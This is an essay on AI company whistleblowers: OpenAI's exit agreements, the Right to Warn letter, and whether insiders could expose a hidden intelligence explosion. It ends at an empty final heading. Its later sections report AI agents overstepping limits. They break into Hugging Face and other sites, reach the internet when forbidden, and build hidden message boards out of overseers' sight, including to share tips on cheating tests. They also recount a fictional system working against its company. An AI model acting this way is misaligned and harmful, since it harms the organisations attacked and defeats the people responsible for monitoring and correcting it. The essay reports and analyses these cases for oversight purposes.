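# AI company whistleblowers, leaks and the Right to Warn campaign as checks on secret AI progress

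## OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the world's most capable AI systems and use them internally before selling them. Outsiders depend on the companies for most of what they know about this work. When a company has kept quiet, its staff have sometimes disclosed the information through resignation posts, documents passed to reporters and complaints to regulators.

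Of the things an AI company might keep secret, many people who study AI risk worry most about an intelligence explosion, which is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI systems. It would start with internal deployment, which is a company's use of its own AI systems, including unreleased ones, for its own work. Each improved system could be used in the next round of research without being sold, so the company's public products might look ordinary throughout. A hidden takeoff is an intelligence explosion that happens inside a company without the knowledge of governments or the public.

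Staff would probably be the first to notice secret progress, through their own work. Experiments that used to take a month would take days, and scores on internal tests would climb between releases. It is less clear how many staff would notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, guessed in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after it exists. He expects leaders to wait longer once they have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. They would fear a public backlash, competitors racing harder, and a shutdown. He expects that only a few teams in an internal silo, plus leadership and security staff, would know what the newest systems could do.

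Asking a company directly may not help much. Greg Casar, a US congressman, wrote to OpenAI in August 2026 about cybersecurity incidents in which its models had taken credentials and data. In a follow-up letter, Casar complained that OpenAI had not said in its reply whether it would keep pursuing "recursively self-improving AI" before it had guardrails to prevent similar incidents.

That leaves insiders, meaning current or former employees or contractors with non-public knowledge of an AI company. What outsiders learn from them depends heavily on how they speak. A public warning is an open statement of concern that reveals no confidential facts. Jacob Coxon gave one in September 2026 when he resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out,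 in a post that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported had more than 115 million views. Readers learn from this what insiders believe, but not what the systems can do. A leak, in which someone passes confidential facts to outsiders without authorisation, can supply that evidence, though the source is often anonymous and may be breaking a contract. A whistleblower report goes to someone who can act on it, such as a regulator, Congress or the company's board. The public may never see the report, but the recipient may be able to demand documents. Where the law forbids the employer to retaliate, the report is a protected disclosure.

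OpenAI insiders used all of these routes between April and July 2024. The affair began with a contract that made it expensive to use even the mildest one, a public warning.

### Kokotajlo's departure

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, and his job included forecasting AI progress. At a previous employer, he had predicted that AGI might arrive in 2050. By June 2024, he saw a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2027 and a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, according to a New York Times story carried by the NZ Herald (2024).

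Kokotajlo had joined OpenAI expecting it to put much more into safety research as its systems grew more capable, and he concluded that it never would. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had a joint "deployment safety board" to review new models before release, but in his experience the reviews rarely slowed anything down. For example, he said that in 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He said the board did nothing to stop a wider rollout when it found out. Microsoft's spokesman disputed this when the story came out and said that the tests had used no OpenAI models. In 2023 Kokotajlo told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company should "pivot to safety". By Kokotajlo's account, Altman claimed to agree, but little changed. Kokotajlo resigned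 in April 2024.

OpenAI then asked him to sign its standard exit papers, which included a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company even on the basis of public facts. If he refused, he stood to lose his vested equity, the share in the company he had already earned. After talking it over with his wife, he told OpenAI that he could not sign because he thought the policy unethical.

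He put the equity at roughly $1.7 million, while a TIME profile of him gave approximately $2 million. In a thread started by simeon_c on the discussion forum LessWrong, he wrote that the equity would have made up at least 85% of his family's net worth, and confirmed to another user that this meant the family had $15 left for every $85 given up. He explained that he wanted to keep the ability to criticise the company, and was "not sure what I'd want to say yet".

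### How the exit agreement worked

The journalist Kelsey Piper described the papers in two stories for the news site Vox. The first, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), appeared on 17 May. The second, published on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents and is the source for most of what follows.

Departing employees received a "general release" giving up legal claims against the company. The papers also contained promises never to criticise OpenAI and to keep the agreement itself secret. Employers commonly pay extra severance to people who sign such agreements, but those who signed OpenAI's only kept the equity they had already earned. A California employment lawyer whom Piper consulted called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

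The founding documents of the company that held employees' equity gave departing employees 60 days to sign before they lost their vested units. But in two cases that Piper reviewed, the papers OpenAI sent expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one employee asked for another week, a representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity".

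Most people signed. When one former employee refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI made a different threat, telling him that unless he signed, it would exclude him from all future tender offers. These are occasional share sales that the company arranges and controls. Because OpenAI is private, its staff cannot sell their shares on a stock exchange and have to wait for a tender offer. Without access to them, he would still own his equity but have no way to turn it into money. The founding documents also let the company, at its "sole and absolute discretion," reduce to zero the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed.

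OpenAI's exit agreements forbade criticism based on public facts, likely because the company's confidentiality agreement already covered everything else. Employees sign that agreement when they join, and it continues to bind them after they leave. Kokotajlo, who signed nothing on his way out, was still bound by his. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, discussed this in remarks that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *OpenAI #8* (2024). She argued that non-disclosure terms already rule out criticism based on anything a person observed inside the company, so a non-disparagement clause adds something only when the criticism rests on public information. A former employee bound by both could not have said that a safety plan on OpenAI's own website looked weak.

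The clause that caused the scandal restricted public warnings. It had little to do with leaks, which the older agreements already covered. The secrecy promise also meant that when OpenAI's former staff said nothing, outsiders could not tell whether they were content or bound by a contract.

Barnes, who had signed the release, could not recall fear of a financial penalty ever affecting what she said. In her experience, the stronger restraints were the confidentiality agreements, the labs' informal power to make life harder for critics and their colleagues, and researchers' wish to be seen as neutral experts rather than campaigners.

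### The reversal of May 2024

Kokotajlo had confirmed on LessWrong on 11 May that he had not signed. Piper's first story came out six days later. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not if people declined to sign. Her sources close to the company understood this as a change of policy.

On Saturday 18 May, Altman apologised on X. He acknowledged a provision about "potential equity cancellation" in the exit papers, said OpenAI had never used it, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

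The documents in the second story made these accounts harder to accept. Kwon had signed a letter telling departing employees that they had to sign the release within 60 days to keep their units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disclosure agreement. Altman had signed the founding documents, which included the clauses on taking back equity, on 10 April 2023. Signing a document does not prove that someone read every clause, but when Vox asked how the equity clauses could have been included without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not directly answer.

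Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions at a staff meeting that same Wednesday, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On Thursday 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed, and Kokotajlo kept his equity after all. OpenAI also dropped the non-disparagement wording from its standard exit papers and released former staff from their old promises, except where "the nondisparagement provision was mutual", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

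Some of the messages said only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than cancelling it. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell in tender offers at the same price "regardless of where they work" and that the company did not expect this to change, which falls short of a promise. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, was released from the ban on criticism but apparently still barred from mentioning that the ban had existed. He wrote to the personnel department and received permission to mention it.

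Still, the release seems to have been real. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed such agreements, and counts only five who have publicly confirmed their release. Piper was better placed to judge, because she had been in touch with about half a dozen former employees before the reversal. All of them later told her they had been released, and she saw no sign that OpenAI had singled them out.

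Kokotajlo's comment revealed almost nothing about OpenAI's technology, but within twelve days the comment and the leak of contracts that followed had forced the company to rewrite its terms. These contracts were easy evidence, because they were signed and dated, any employment lawyer could judge them, and hundreds of people had copies. An insider trying to show that a company's research had sharply accelerated would have a harder time on each count.

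### The letter of 4 June 2024

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had advised the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, approached Kokotajlo after the Vox story and agreed to represent a group of former OpenAI employees for free. On 4 June, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind (TIME, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers From the Public*, 2024). Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The well-known AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

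The Right to Warn letter argues that AI companies know much that outsiders don't about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how large the risks are. It says the companies have only weak obligations to share this information with governments, none to share it with the public, and strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments can oversee the companies effectively, the letter argues, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, but confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company. The letter considers ordinary whistleblower protections insufficient because they cover reports of illegal acts, and many of the risks "are not yet regulated".

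A hidden takeoff is a clean example of that gap. Suppose an engineer in June 2024 had found that an unreleased system was doing most of a company's research. No US statute made that illegal. She would have had something of enormous public importance to report and, in the ordinary sense, no wrongdoing. (A federal bill introduced in 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, aims at this problem.)

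The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that bar criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested benefits.
2. It will give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff take concerns to the public as well as to those bodies, so long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
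4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

OpenAI had largely conceded the first principle twelve days earlier. The fourth goes much further than the others because only it would protect someone who disclosed a company's secrets to the public. Under it, employees should still avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. Once a company has an adequate anonymous process that reaches all three recipients in the second principle, employees should use it before going public. Until then, they "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public".

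Under that last condition, a company without an adequate channel would have had no right to be told first. Two of the signatories, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, explained that the purpose was to get the channels built and used, according to Mowshowitz, who adds that companies would probably not bother unless neglecting them had consequences. The signatories did not say who decides whether a process is adequate or when it has failed, so an employee and a company could disagree about either.

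### How people received it

OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems", agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and would keep engaging with governments and civil society. She also cited an anonymous integrity hotline for employees. Google did not comment. The hotline meets part of the letter's second principle, but it goes to the company, and the signatories' complaint was that they could speak to no one else. Jacob Hilton, another signatory, illustrated the gap with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's thorough published plan for testing dangerous capabilities. If commercial pressure left the testers too little time to carry it out properly, the public would have no good way of finding out, and an employee who knew would have no one outside the company to tell.

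In *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), the technology newsletter Platformer wrote that "anyone looking for jaw-dropping allegations from the whistleblowers will likely leave disappointed." It found one specific charge in the press coverage, the Bing test, and Microsoft denied it. Platformer suggested that the charges perhaps felt thin because the signatories' contracts forbade them to say more.

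That defence is probably right in part. Kokotajlo was still under his confidentiality agreement, but he had written in May that he did not yet know what he wanted to say. Nanda said that he had nothing he currently wished to warn about at his current or former employer, and that he signed because he thought any company trying to build AGI should have to earn public trust. At least some of the signatories were asking for a channel to use later, so the letter is poor evidence that they were withholding a secret in 2024.

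The sharpest criticism came from Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, who agreed that whistleblower protections had to exist in some form but called the letter "a serious error". He argued that confidential information from a leading AI company can be dangerous in itself, and that the fourth principle would let safety staff release it on their own judgement. He thought it would have been enough to ask for the freedom to discuss risk without sharing confidential material. He also feared for what he called a "delicate and important trust equilibrium". By his account, researchers at the leading labs had always been free to worry about catastrophe in public, with their bosses' support, as long as they did not share confidential information. If safety staff became known as people who might leak it, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings.

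Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that this did not match her experience. She said colleagues there included her in launch discussions knowing that she might delay a launch, because they wanted to hear serious concerns and trusted her to be reasonable. Her answer addresses only half of Achiam's point, since objecting in a meeting is different from publishing what was said there. But Achiam's account of the equilibrium, with its single rule about secrets, is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own practice. Until 23 May, the company had required departing employees to promise lifelong silence or lose their equity. Mowshowitz also doubted the single rule, and pointed to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed for leaking. Aschenbrenner said that the document he was accused of leaking contained nothing confidential, and that the real reason for his dismissal was a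 memo he had sent the board about poor security.

Achiam's narrower request also leads to the problem Platformer complained about, because insiders who leave out confidential facts will sound vague and readers will discount what they say. That may be tolerable in most disputes about safety culture, but in a hidden takeoff the confidential facts would be all the evidence. On the other hand, his worry about meetings applies especially strongly to a hidden takeoff, because a management that feared disclosure could respond by telling fewer people, and few people might know to begin with.

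Mowshowitz took a position between the two camps. He thought the first three principles should be uncontroversial but the fourth went too far, because companies could not credibly promise not to retaliate and the constant threat of disclosure would do real damage. He distinguished among the possible penalties, though, and considered protection from lawsuits and blacklisting a highly reasonable minimum. Ideally, he wrote, each company would have its own procedure, and a regulator could take the information in confidence if that procedure failed. He also thought that if things were bad enough, an employee should speak anyway and accept the consequences.

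The following month, in July 2024, some of OpenAI's insiders filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, alleging that the company's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from warning regulators. Five senators wrote to Altman about it. According to AIWI, no one, including the commission, has disclosed whether it took any action.

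## The case that insiders would expose a hidden takeoff

Some people think an AI company could not hide an intelligence explosion even if its leaders wanted to. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out their reasoning, although its author disagrees with it. The company would have to put substantial resources into the effort, so many of its staff would know that research had sped up enormously. AI company employees "don't take secrecy or security particularly seriously", and a secret that hundreds of people know is very hard to keep.

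The essay also grants that a bigger secret is more likely to leak. Most trade secrets give employees no reason to tell anyone, but an engineer who believes that her company's newest system might kill her family has a strong reason, and only one such engineer needs to speak up for the secret to get out.

She might also have more leverage over her employer than most workers do. The best machine learning researchers are so scarce that some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*. Their employers largely let them post their opinions about the AI race. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI staff also say they helped persuade the company to stop resisting regulation and work with state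 lawmakers, though a spokesperson attributed the change to what the company was seeing in its own technology. But persuading a company to change its donations is much safer than revealing its secrets. Just before Curi's article appeared, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

News could also spread between companies. Researchers move from one to another, as Coxon did when he left OpenAI for Anthropic, and they keep their old friends. Gossip between companies matters because a researcher who hears about a rival's breakthrough at a party has signed no confidentiality agreement with that rival. But this is the hardest part of the argument to check, because gossip leaves few records.

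Outsiders would still have to believe what they heard. One concern in the essay was that people would dismiss a post announcing an intelligence explosion as hype. A commenter replied that a whistleblower could bring proof, such as logs of a model doing research on its own, internal papers, or extensive correspondence about the results. After this exchange, one participant said they had "updated upwards a bit" on whether a whistleblower could be credible, and suggested that potential whistleblowers plan in advance what evidence they would need and whom they would contact.

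### The leak in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, includes a leak of this kind. Staff at its fictional company, OpenBrain, go to parties and live with housemates from other AI companies. In May 2027, a government contract requires OpenBrain to tighten security, and the company sidelines or fires people sympathetic to AI safety, fearing they might blow the whistle. By June, its AI systems have made algorithmic progress ten times faster, and by September an unreleased system called Agent-4 has raised that to about fifty times. The safety team then finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company and circulates a memo.

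In October, a whistleblower leaks the memo to the New York Times, and the public hears of Agent-4 for the first time. The backlash is massive: Congress subpoenas executives and members of the safety team, and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House, already nervous, sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives, and the worried researchers get a chance to tell it that OpenBrain should stop using Agent-4.

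The leak forces a decision, and the scenario branches there into two endings, one in which the project slows down and one in which it races ahead. In the racing version, OpenBrain has superintelligence by December, which leaves the public about two months to react. By the scenario's multipliers, the company makes roughly eight years of ordinary progress in algorithms between the start of June and the leak.

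OpenBrain's takeoff is only partly hidden. The president has known about the internal systems since the spring, and in July the company announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a weaker model to the public. Evidence of danger leaks within weeks of the memo, but the speed-up itself had gone on for months without anyone taking it to the press. Because the scenario is fiction, it shows what some well-informed forecasters found plausible, not how often real insiders talk.

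### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon's case is better evidence, at least about whether insiders will speak when they stand to lose something by it. He was a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first main stage of building a model. On 8 September 2026 he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He complained that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, though he did not say it was fake. He also said that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped.

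Coxon told Axios that he had left Anthropic before any of his equity vested, so he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He kept his equity in OpenAI, however. The Anthropic equity he gave up was not yet his, whereas Kokotajlo had risked losing equity he already owned.

Several colleagues still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger leads the company's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He wrote that Coxon was "correct", put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Another employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that this could happen in the next few years. A company that wanted to hide a takeoff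 would have to keep it from people like these or persuade them to stay quiet.

Within days of the warning, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Ted Lieu promoted his bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, Bernie Sanders said that he and Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI, and Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. Reuters reported that the reaction was broader than it had been to earlier warnings by OpenAI and Anthropic staff (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *‘AI could kill all humans’*). Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, also said that he, Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, were preparing a bill together.

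Congressional leaders showed little urgency. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson gave no sign of planning a broad AI bill. One senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. In early October, ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) described Congress as inactive but reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Altman, and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI had all said within days that they agreed AI development needed to slow down.

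But Coxon only gave a public warning, while the argument that insiders would expose a hidden takeoff depends on people disclosing secrets. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was worried about where the pressure to race would later lead. His resignation shows that an insider will give up money and a career to say what he fears, but not that he or anyone else would hand over confidential evidence and risk a lawsuit. He may, however, have had no such evidence to give.

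He went a little further on 5 October, when he testified voluntarily to the New York City Council. He said that AI now wrote most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer checked it very carefully, according to Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*. This suggests that employees may understand less of what their systems are doing than the argument assumes. Kokotajlo, testifying under subpoena, gave the example of an internal OpenAI test in which AI agents reached the open internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He said OpenAI took days to find out. Staff would be less likely to miss a sharp rise in the pace of research than one misbehaving test, but they could report it only if they noticed it.

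The hearing also gave insiders a new way to disclose what they know. Council speaker Julie Menin invited current and former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*).

### The petition of July 2026

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, a much larger group of employees at leading AI companies petitioned the US government about the intelligence explosion. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says the companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and warns of a real risk that capabilities will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. It asks the government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing that work. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a personal comment that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence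 explosion".

The Right to Warn letter had thirteen signatories in 2024. *Pacing the Frontier* had more than 1,100 on the day it came out, and the software blogger Simon Willison later reported 1,324. Its signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and smaller companies. This makes it hard to argue that only a few dissidents in the industry are afraid of a takeoff.

It is much weaker evidence of whether they would defy an employer. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the result, as Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous when the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on 28 July.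 Some may have just valued their privacy, but if nearly a quarter of the signatories preferred to hide their names on a statement that their bosses supported, few of them would be likely to put their names to a leak.

### What has leaked

Anonymous sources have revealed a good deal. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* reports 30 "selected" anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of them related to AI safety. AIWI says the anonymous disclosures from that one year outnumbered all the named cases it had documented across nearly a decade.

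AIWI does not explain how it selected the 30, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often insiders leak or whether leaks are becoming more common. It also exists to support whistleblowers, which gives it a reason to count generously. It describes sixteen cases individually. If these are the safety cases, the category is loose, because they include slow progress on OpenAI's Stargate data centres and a Pentagon contract for Musk's company xAI that lacked the typical vetting. In a few cases, the sources were government officials who had never worked for an AI company.

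Even so, several cases suggest that staff talk when something troubles them. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's safety testing told the Financial Times in April 2025 that the company had cut the time for testing its flagship models from months to days. More than 30 current and former xAI workers described users' requests for sexual images of children. A single Meta employee apparently exposed a 200-page internal policy that allowed chatbots to engage children "romantically or sensually". Meta confirmed that the document was real and revised it, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies. Someone even told The Information that OpenAI's security team had built a custom version of ChatGPT to search staff messages and documents for the sources of news stories.

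Leaks about unreleased models are the closest precedent for exposing a hidden takeoff. In May 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported on Llama 4 Behemoth, a large model that Meta had announced in April while still training it. Anonymous engineers said it was "not ready", and outsiders learned of the trouble within about six weeks of the announcement. But the leak was about disappointing progress on a model Meta had already announced. A company in a hidden takeoff would be concealing a success, and the public might not know the system's name.

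Microsoft's alleged test of the unreleased GPT-4 in India in 2022, which the company denied, is a closer parallel. Kokotajlo made the allegation public in June 2024, about a year and a half later, when GPT-4 had been on sale for over a year. In March 2025, the Wall Street Journal published a similar account by a journalist who had conducted more than 250 interviews. At the speeds imagined in *AI 2027*, a delay of a year and a half would make the disclosure useless.

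None of the sixteen cases revealed that AI was speeding up a company's own research. There may have been nothing hidden to reveal, or the people who knew may have kept quiet, and we can't tell which from a list of successful leaks.

### Public figures for insiders to contradict

Insiders would find it easier to raise an alarm if companies published figures on how much AI speeds up their own research. If an employee says only that research is "going incredibly fast", outsiders can't easily tell the warning from ordinary enthusiasm. But suppose OpenAI announced that its AI systems could do 60% of its research tasks unaided, and a researcher there knew the real figure was 95%. She could make the specific claim that the published number was false. Reporters would know what to ask, colleagues could confirm it, and one internal chart might be enough to prove it.

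Kokotajlo proposed reporting requirements in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. Once its systems reached certain benchmark scores, a company would have to publish its best internal results on every capability of interest, along with its argument that the systems are safe. It would also have to encourage employees to criticise that argument in public without getting their posts approved first.

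Without such requirements, a company that published figures would choose what to measure, and an accurate average could hide a breakthrough in the work that matters most. The company could also stop publishing. If it stopped just as the figures were rising steeply, outsiders would at least have a reason to ask its staff why.

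## The case that a takeoff could stay hidden

A company can hide a takeoff more easily if hardly anyone inside it knows. The silo that Kokotajlo expects might hold dozens of people in a company of thousands, so most of the employees who might have talked would not know about the takeoff.

Automation could shrink the group further. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that people who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, and that AI systems able to do the helpers' work would remove this check. By the same reasoning, a company whose AI systems did the work of 400 engineers would not have to tell that many people what it was working on.

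Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, worry in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that progress could speed up without outsiders noticing once AI companies automate their own research. Outsiders would see few signs of it if a company no longer needed to hire researchers or sell its best model. An insider who truthfully reported the speed-up would then have less public evidence to support her account.

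Staff who know something may each know too little to be alarmed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes such a case. In late May 2026, an internal team noticed an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, using a shared server as a message board. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 4 July, heavy agent activity crashed the server. The leaders who handled the response did not know about the message board. Their repairs happened to erase it, but after they restarted the tests, the agents built another by 8 July. If a company divided the work on purpose, one team might see experiments finishing early while another saw its share of the computers shrink, and neither would have much to tell a reporter.

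A takeoff would also have no obvious starting point. An engineer whose team worked twice as fast as the year before, and later three times as fast, could see each step as ordinary progress. The memo that leaks in *AI 2027* is easier to act on than a gradual speedup because it is a single document about a specific danger.

An employee who decides to speak out might do so too late to matter. Raising the concern with her manager, waiting for an answer, finding a lawyer and persuading a newspaper to publish could easily take three months. If research were running at ten times its normal speed, the company would make two and a half years of ordinary progress in that time.

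Pay and loyalty give people reasons to wait even longer. Few departing OpenAI employees risked their equity as Kokotajlo did. Someone who joined a company to make its systems safer would lose her influence over them if the company caught her leaking. If she also believed, as Coxon said many researchers did, that a less careful rival would take the lead, she might think keeping the secret was the responsible choice.

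### The odds of a leak

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the number of people who know. Suppose that each of N people has the same small chance p of talking in any year, whatever the others do. Each stays silent for a year with probability 1 − p, so all of them stay silent for t years with probability (1 − p)^(Nt). When p is small, this is very close to e^(−pNt), and the chance of exposure is about

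1 − e^(−pNt)

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.003, so about one insider in 330 talks each year. If 1,000 people know for a year, the chance of exposure is 95%. If 50 people know for six months, it is 7%. A company that wanted at least an even chance of keeping the secret for six months could tell up to about 460 people.

People who trust insiders to speak out would reply that the estimate of how likely each person is to talk should be higher for a secret this frightening. If the 50 people were ten times as likely to talk, the chance of exposure within six months would rise from 7% to 53%.

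Nobody has measured p for AI companies. The best-known estimate for conspiracies in general is from the physicist David Grimes's *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), which used three that had come to light: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, the Tuskegee syphilis experiment and the FBI's use of flawed forensic evidence. His most cautious figure was about four in a million per person per year, roughly 750 times lower than 0.003. At that rate, a secret shared by 1,000 people would have only a 0.4% chance of being exposed within a year.

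That figure is almost certainly too low for AI companies. It implies that a company of 5,000 people would have one leak every fifty years, whereas OpenAI has had several in the past two years. Grimes deliberately lowered the figure by making assumptions that favoured the conspirators, including large estimates of how many people knew. But he could only study exposed conspiracies, which biases the figure upward.

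The formula also leaves out how people influence one another. After Kokotajlo said publicly that he had refused to sign, other people gave Piper hundreds of pages of contracts. A dismissal can have the opposite effect, making a whole department more cautious on the same day. The formula also counts any disclosure as exposure, even if nobody believes it.

### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

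In 2026, OpenAI's agents got into other organisations' computer systems, and the way the public found out is a partial test of these arguments. The first public account of the main breach came from the victim, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into the company. Hugging Face did not know whose model it was.

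OpenAI apparently did not know either. By its own account, its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and it told the public the next day. Critics have pointed out that OpenAI disclosed its part only after the victim had spoken publicly. If OpenAI's timeline is right, it did not disclose its role sooner because it did not know about it, and no insider could have exposed that role before 20 July.

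In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, it added that the second model was an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release. OpenAI had begun this stage of the model's training in May or June. So for some weeks the company had a system more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it told the public about it only after the agents had attacked another company.

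Outsiders also uncovered the next incident. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a little-used German programming site, between May and June. The agents used the site to swap tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests. Researchers found the edits in late August, and Reuters published the story on 4 September.

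In this case, some insiders knew and kept quiet. Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the activity for weeks and that executives had pressed them not to talk about it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but the employees' complaint was about executives. The company did not say when it had learned of the incident, and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents. The European Commission later confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki but would not say when, so a regulator may have known before the public did.

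Members of Congress had meanwhile been questioning OpenAI. On 2 September, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) published his complaint that OpenAI's answers about the Hugging Face breach were "insufficient" and that the company had not released the logs he had requested. In his letter, Casar pointed out that METR, which had investigated the breach, still listed "whether this was part of a broader pattern" as an open question. Reuters published the wiki story two days later. Rep. Pat Ryan said he and Casar had asked OpenAI about similar cases and the company had refused to answer.

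More cases followed. On 17 September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and looked for weaknesses in the site as early as May. Later that month, the New York Times published stories about an Australian Medicare site and US government agencies' websites. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) cites these stories as evidence that companies share only what they want to. Around the start of October, OpenAI announced that it had alerted more than 100 organisations to "misaligned agent activity".

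Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and according to the employees, the company added no new security measures. The New York Times saw the messages and published the story on 29 September. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the story's opening.

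The two raised the matter internally, as companies usually ask worried staff to do. Their warning reached people with the power to act on it but, by their account, changed nothing. The public heard about the warning ten weeks after OpenAI had admitted its part in the breach, when it was too late to prevent it.

### The dismissals of October 2026

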